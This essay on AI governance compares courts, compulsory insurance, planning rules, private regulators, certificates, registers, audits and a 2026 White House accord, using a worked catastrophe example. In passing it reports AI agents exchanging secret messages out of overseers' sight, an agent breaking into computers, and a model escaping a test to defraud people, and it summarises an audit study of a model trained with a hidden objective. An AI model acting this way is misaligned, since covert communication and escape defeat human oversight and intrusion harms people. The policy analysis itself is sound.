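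The incidents also weaken the case for mandatory reporting, the defenders' favourite remedy. If the law had forced OpenAI to report the Medicare breach on the day it found out, Australia would have learned of it about a month sooner, but the longer part of the delay came before OpenAI knew. To shorten that part, a law would have to make companies monitor their models and read the results. Officials could require this without knowing what the companies would find, but they would have to know whom to ask. If an inspector had asked OpenAI in June whether its agents were sending each other secret messages, the people responsible for security might have sincerely said no, while a team that had seen it happen in May might have said yes.

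## Forms of AI oversight that rely less on government knowledge

An official needs to know a lot about an AI company to know whom to question inside it. Several proposals would make the official's job easier by leaving the difficult judgements to courts, insurers, private inspectors or the developers themselves. Most of these arrangements can handle frequent, moderate harms, but very large and very unlikely harms are much harder for them to handle.

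Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets is about to release a model, and the release has a 0.1% chance of leading to $1 trillion of damage, perhaps because somebody uses the model to make a pathogen. The expected harm is $1 billion. The company could halve the chance by spending $50 million on safeguards. This would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so the spending would be worthwhile for society. In practice nobody would know these figures, and the forms of oversight differ in who has to estimate them.

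### Courts and existing law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that the general law of negligence, defective products and fraud can deal with most new technologies. He thinks legislators cannot know enough to write good rules for a particular machine. One of his examples is a 1901 Minnesota law that required lift operators to hold a licence, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. He thinks courts do better because they "resolve actual disputes with known facts", and each side has a reason to bring out the facts.

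Liability law works well for many harms. ChatGPT once stated falsely that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. A court hearing such a claim has to establish that the statement was false, and whether the company was careless or left the mistake in place after learning of it, but it does not have to predict anything. Courts can also handle cases where nobody can fully explain why a machine failed. After some Toyota cars accelerated by themselves, a federal judge let the lawsuits go ahead in 2013 even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software fault.

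Dickinson points out that courts have other options when fault is hard to prove. One is strict liability, which makes a developer pay whether or not it was careless. Another, proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, would compare the harm an AI system causes with the average harm caused by people and other systems doing the same task. That would work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to calculate an average, but not for the $1 trillion catastrophe, for which there is no average.

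After the catastrophe, a court could probably reach the right verdict on the missing safeguards. Under a test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge in New York harbour, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Here the safeguards would have cost $50 million and prevented $500 million in harm. But Dickinson wants the law to respond "after the harm, not before the idea", so only the company's fear of being sued can protect the victims.

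Like the owner of the virus laboratory, the company cannot lose more than it has. A 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $10 million, only 1% of the expected harm. The safeguards would halve that chance, saving shareholders an expected $5 million at a cost of $50 million. Strict liability would make no difference, because the problem is the company's limited assets, not the difficulty of proving fault. The safeguards would pay for themselves only if the company had at least $100 billion to lose. A few developers are worth more than that, but much of their market value would disappear on the day of the catastrophe.

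The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a model causes a small harm in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If there were a 10% chance of such a near miss, an award of $10 billion would make the company face the full $1 billion of expected harm. But to set the award, the court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, and it would know no more about that than the legislators Dickinson distrusts. A judge asked to block a release beforehand would have the same difficulty. In either case, both sides would hire expert witnesses, and a judge with no technical training would have to decide which were reliable.

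In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) adds some practical objections. Most lawsuits end in dismissal or a settlement, so they give later courts little guidance, and only about half of the money reaches the victims. Victims also tend to sue whoever is richest. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest of the three companies to sue, even if it had contributed very little.

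### Compulsory insurance

A government could require the company to insure against damage it could not pay for. An insurer covering the whole $1 trillion would expect to lose $1 billion on the policy and would charge at least that much. If the safeguards halved the chance of that damage, the premium could fall by about $500 million, so the company would gain by spending $50 million on them. Officials would not have to judge the safeguards, because the insurer would have a strong financial reason to do so.

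No insurer could honour such a policy. At the end of 2024 the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital to cover disasters of every kind. With a smaller policy of $50 billion, the safeguards would save the insurer $25 million and the company $5 million, which is still too little to make them worth buying. The cover would have to reach $90 billion for that. American nuclear power stations have only about $16 billion of cover, from private insurance that their owners must buy and a common fund that the owners must pay into after a serious accident. Congress would decide what to do about any further damage.

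The insurer would also struggle to set a premium because it would have no past accidents to go by. If its experts put the chance of an accident between 0.01% and 1%, the fair price of $90 billion of cover could be anything from $9 million to $900 million. The insurer would also have to check whether the company had installed the safeguards, since otherwise careful and careless companies would pay the same. It would need to know how likely losses are to occur together, too. Houses mostly burn down one at a time, so premiums on the other houses cover each loss, but a fault in a popular model could affect thousands of customers on the same day.

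Insurers have sometimes acquired this sort of knowledge. From 1866 the American company Hartford Steam Boiler insured and inspected boilers. Explosions were common, so its engineers were able to learn which kinds of boiler were likely to explode.

Insurers who cannot estimate a risk may refuse to cover it. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, when court awards had become unpredictable, vaccine makers, day-care centres and towns struggled to find insurance they could afford. If the law required insurance for a model and no insurer would provide it, releasing the model would be illegal. That might be sensible, but the release would be blocked because insurers did not know how dangerous the model was, and an explicit ban for the same reason would be more transparent.

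Officials would still have to judge how bad the worst case could be to set the amount of cover. They would also have to check that the insurer could pay and that the policy's exclusions did not rule out the catastrophe.

### Rules that make companies plan

If neither officials nor insurers know enough about a hazard, the state can order the company to study it. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A traditional rule prescribes equipment or methods, and a performance standard prescribes a result, such as a limit on emissions. A management-based rule requires a company to identify its own hazards, write a plan to control them and keep records. Under food-safety rules, for example, a factory has to work out where contamination could enter, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record whether it keeps to them. Coglianese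 and Lazer thought the approach most useful where companies differ a lot and results are hard to measure. Both are true of AI safety, and California's and New York's requirements for safety plans are management-based rules.

The best evidence comes from pollution regulation. In the early 1990s, fourteen American states began to require or encourage factories to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. Lori Bennear (2007) compared some 31,000 factories and found that those subject to the planning rules cut their releases by nearly 30% more than the others. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because the factories had found the cheap improvements by then. Factories often save money by wasting less of a chemical, so their managers already had a reason to make the improvements that planning revealed. The AI company has no such reason, because the $50 million safeguards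 that a good plan might reveal would still save it only $5 million.

The approach has a worse record with rare disasters. Since 1992 a federal rule has required American refineries to analyse and manage their hazards. In 2005 an explosion at a BP refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Government investigators found that the safety regulator had done very few of the thorough inspections needed to tell whether refineries were following their plans. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe. But the precautions that prevent falls and cuts do little to prevent explosions. An AI company could make the same mistake if it treated the number of harmful requests its model refused as a sign that the model was safe.

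Plans can also be worthless. After BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, reporters found that the company's government-approved spill plan discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and listed as an expert a scientist who had died years earlier. An official could have caught the walrus error without any engineering knowledge. Under a planning rule, officials do not have to know the answer themselves, but they must still read the plan and be able to recognise a bad one.

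### Licensed private regulators

Instead of judging each company's plan, the state could have specialists do it. In the system that Hadfield and Clark call a regulatory market, the government decides what result it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Every AI developer has to hire one of them. The private regulators choose the methods, and they compete on price and convenience. If one of them fails to deliver the result, the government can suspend or withdraw its licence. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.)

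Hadfield and Clark expect the competition to attract engineers and investors who would never work for a government. An engineer who has built AI models for years could start a company that inspects them, using the practical knowledge that Hayek thought officials could not collect. Hadfield and Clark also doubt that public employees would have the incentives to invent new ways of testing models. This is probably too pessimistic, given the record of Britain's AI Security Institute.

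The system could also work across borders without a treaty. In one of their examples, seven private regulators check facial recognition software by different methods. Some audit the training data, others test the results, and one asks panels of people. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. A software company can then choose one regulator that several countries have licensed, and no country has to give up its own standards.

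Governments can most easily require a result when officials can count it. A government can require that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, and a private regulator whose clients' cars keep crashing will soon lose its licence. Counting does not work for rare catastrophes. If developers release ten models a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the government should expect one a century. If a lenient private regulator let the risk double, the expected rate would be one every fifty years, and several governments would leave office before anybody noticed the difference.

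Hadfield and Clark recognise that biological weapons need another approach. They would have a group of experts license testing companies under the general principle that the companies' work should give "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise the requirement as they learned. This is sensible, but the government must still employ people who can judge the danger. It would need fewer because they would examine perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of every developer.

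If the experts judge badly, competition makes matters worse, because a private regulator that does not insist on the safeguards saves its client $50 million and should easily find clients. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their mortgage bonds and could switch agencies if they disliked the rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed. The law had shielded them from liability for their mistakes, and no government body supervised them properly. Competition could also fail if only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, because they may not provide enough work for several private regulators.

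A government can test private regulators before a disaster happens by giving them a model with a known fault and seeing which of them find it. Officials would need to know only what fault they had planted. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective without disclosing it, then asked four teams to find the problem. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, but a private regulator that missed it should not inspect real models.

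### Certificates in exchange for legal protection

Ball takes much of his scheme from Hadfield and Clark but makes it voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies, which would each publish safety and security standards and inspect their members once a year. A developer that met the standards would receive a certificate, and victims could not sue it for harm that other people did with its models. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its own use of a model caused the harm, as when a model escapes from a test and defrauds people.

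The offer of legal protection rests on a comparison with other basic technologies. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its network, and Ball thinks that a company selling intelligence, which people use for everything, should not be liable for everything they do with it. The comparison is fair for ordinary fraud but weaker for pathogens, because a telephone company does not normally listen to calls, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse such requests and watch for customers who keep making them.

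In the example, society would lose little by granting the protection, because the threat of lawsuits was hardly deterring the company. The protection would also give the company little reason to apply for a certificate, since avoiding lawsuits over the catastrophe is worth only $10 million to it. If the certificate required the $50 million safeguards, the company would apply only if it gained at least $40 million of other benefits, such as protection from smaller lawsuits. Ball expects customers such as banks and hospitals to prefer certified developers, and this might well be worth more to the company than any legal protection. He also suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, for example those below $500 million.

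Ball suggests a way to stop developers from flocking to the most lenient private body. If the commission found that a body had been negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer certified by that body would lose its protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a body with careless members. Ball admits that this is "a blunt instrument". It could also be hard to use, because it would punish developers that had done nothing wrong. Something similar happened in accounting after the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left the United States with only four large firms. When prosecutors settled a criminal case against one of them, KPMG, in 2005 instead of taking it to trial, many people thought they were afraid of losing another firm.

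The commission would have no general power to make rules, and Ball wants it to judge private bodies only on whether they are technically capable of doing their job. This restriction keeps politics out, but technical capability is also what officials are least able to judge. If they could easily tell a competent inspector of AI models from an incompetent one, they would already know much of what the private bodies are supposed to find out for them.

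### Registers of models and agents

Under Hadfield's proposed register of frontier models, developers would report how much computation and data went into a model, how many parameters it has, how they tested it and what they know about its dangers. They would not have to pass any test. Only the government would receive the information, and its staff could compare all the developers' reports and see things that no single company knew. Hadfield would start with models just beyond the largest in use because the state knows least about them, not because danger begins at that size.

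Customers would do much of the enforcement. A business would have to check that a model was registered before buying access to it, just as an employer in the United States has to check that a new worker has the right to work there. An unregistered model would then be hard to sell. The government could also suspend a registration, and the suspension could take effect within hours if customers' software checked the register each time they used the model. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, officials could suspend similar models until somebody had tested them for it.

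Hadfield also wants a register of AI agents, which can sign contracts, set prices and hire people with little supervision. Someone cheated by an agent needs to know whom to sue. Companies already register a name and an address for legal papers, and she thinks agents will need something similar, whether the law holds their users responsible or one day lets people sue the agents themselves. A register would help with agents that deal openly with other people, but it would have helped Hugging Face much less, because an agent can break into a computer without identifying itself.

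A register would not by itself make the company buy the safeguards. It would help later if officials saw a warning and acted on it, but they would need expertise to recognise the warning and to decide whether it justified shutting down a product that thousands of businesses rely on. The information would also come from the developers, who cannot report dangers they have never tested for.

### Audit laws and voluntary promises

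Legislators have begun to borrow from these proposals. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have private bodies certify AI models and give the developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

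An audit requirement can achieve very little if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues showed this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with several hundred factories in Gujarat, India, that already had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% broke it when the researchers had the same chimneys measured again. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories cut their pollution.

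The auditors in Gujarat already knew how to measure smoke, and they began reporting honestly when someone other than the plants they audited paid them and might check their work. A government could do most of this for AI without understanding the models. It could assign auditors and pay them from a fee on developers. Repeating a sample of their tests would take real expertise, but much less than testing every model. However, two competent auditors might disagree about how to test whether a model is dangerous, whereas smoke has an agreed measurement and a legal limit.

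The White House has so far preferred to rely on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence". It commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent auditor to check them again, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the results. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document is not legally binding, puts no agency in charge and sets no penalties. The accord also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. President Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

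In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her company sells audits of AI systems, so she has an interest in the answer. For company accounts, the United States created a board to inspect accounting firms in 2002, after the Enron scandal. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious shortcomings in nearly half of the audits they examined. They choose riskier audits to examine, so the average audit is probably better. Still, they found these shortcomings even though accountants have had agreed standards for generations, and AI auditors have hardly any.

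CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They also agreed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the companies have to settle the standards. The companies will also choose their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did.

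The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force around the time it was signed, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A new federal group, the "Super Intelligence Force", is also due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI by about the beginning of February 2027, 120 days after its creation on 4 October. In the meantime, the Federal Trade Commission could try using existing law to argue that a company that breaks a safety promise is deceiving its customers. It has long treated companies that break their published privacy policies this way.

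The companies have also made a more unusual promise, to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works beside the staff for months can learn things that no form would cover. At OpenAI she might have heard about the agents' secret message board in May. She would need legal powers only to make the company act or to tell the public over its objections.

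Working so closely with a company can also weaken an inspector's independence. American aviation officials had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of its 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The people who knew the aircraft best had been judging it, as critics of state control recommend. Hadfield and Clark blame inadequate and badly underfunded government oversight, a problem that government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes.

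| Arrangement | What the state must know | When it must know it | Would the company add the $50 million safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and existing law | Whether the company took reasonable care | After the harm | Only if it had at least $100 billion to lose |
| Compulsory insurance | How much cover to require, and whether the insurer could pay | Before release | Yes, if cover reached $90 billion and the insurer could tell that the safeguards worked |
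| Management-based rules | Whether the company's plan is serious and its staff follow it | Before release and at inspections | Only if officials insisted on a plan that included them |
| Regulatory markets | What result to require, and whether each private regulator achieves it | When licensing, and continually afterwards | Yes, if the government could detect lenient regulators |
| Ball's certificates | Whether each private body is competent | When licensing, and at regular reviews | Only if the certificate was worth more than it cost |
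| Registration | Which models exist, and which warnings justify a suspension | Before release and whenever a warning appears | Not because of the register alone |
| Compulsory audits | Whether auditors are independent and their tests are sound | At each audit | Only if the audit had to cover them and a bad result had consequences |
| White House accord and evaluator pledges | Very little, unless it wants to know whether companies keep their promises | No fixed time | Only if it chose to |
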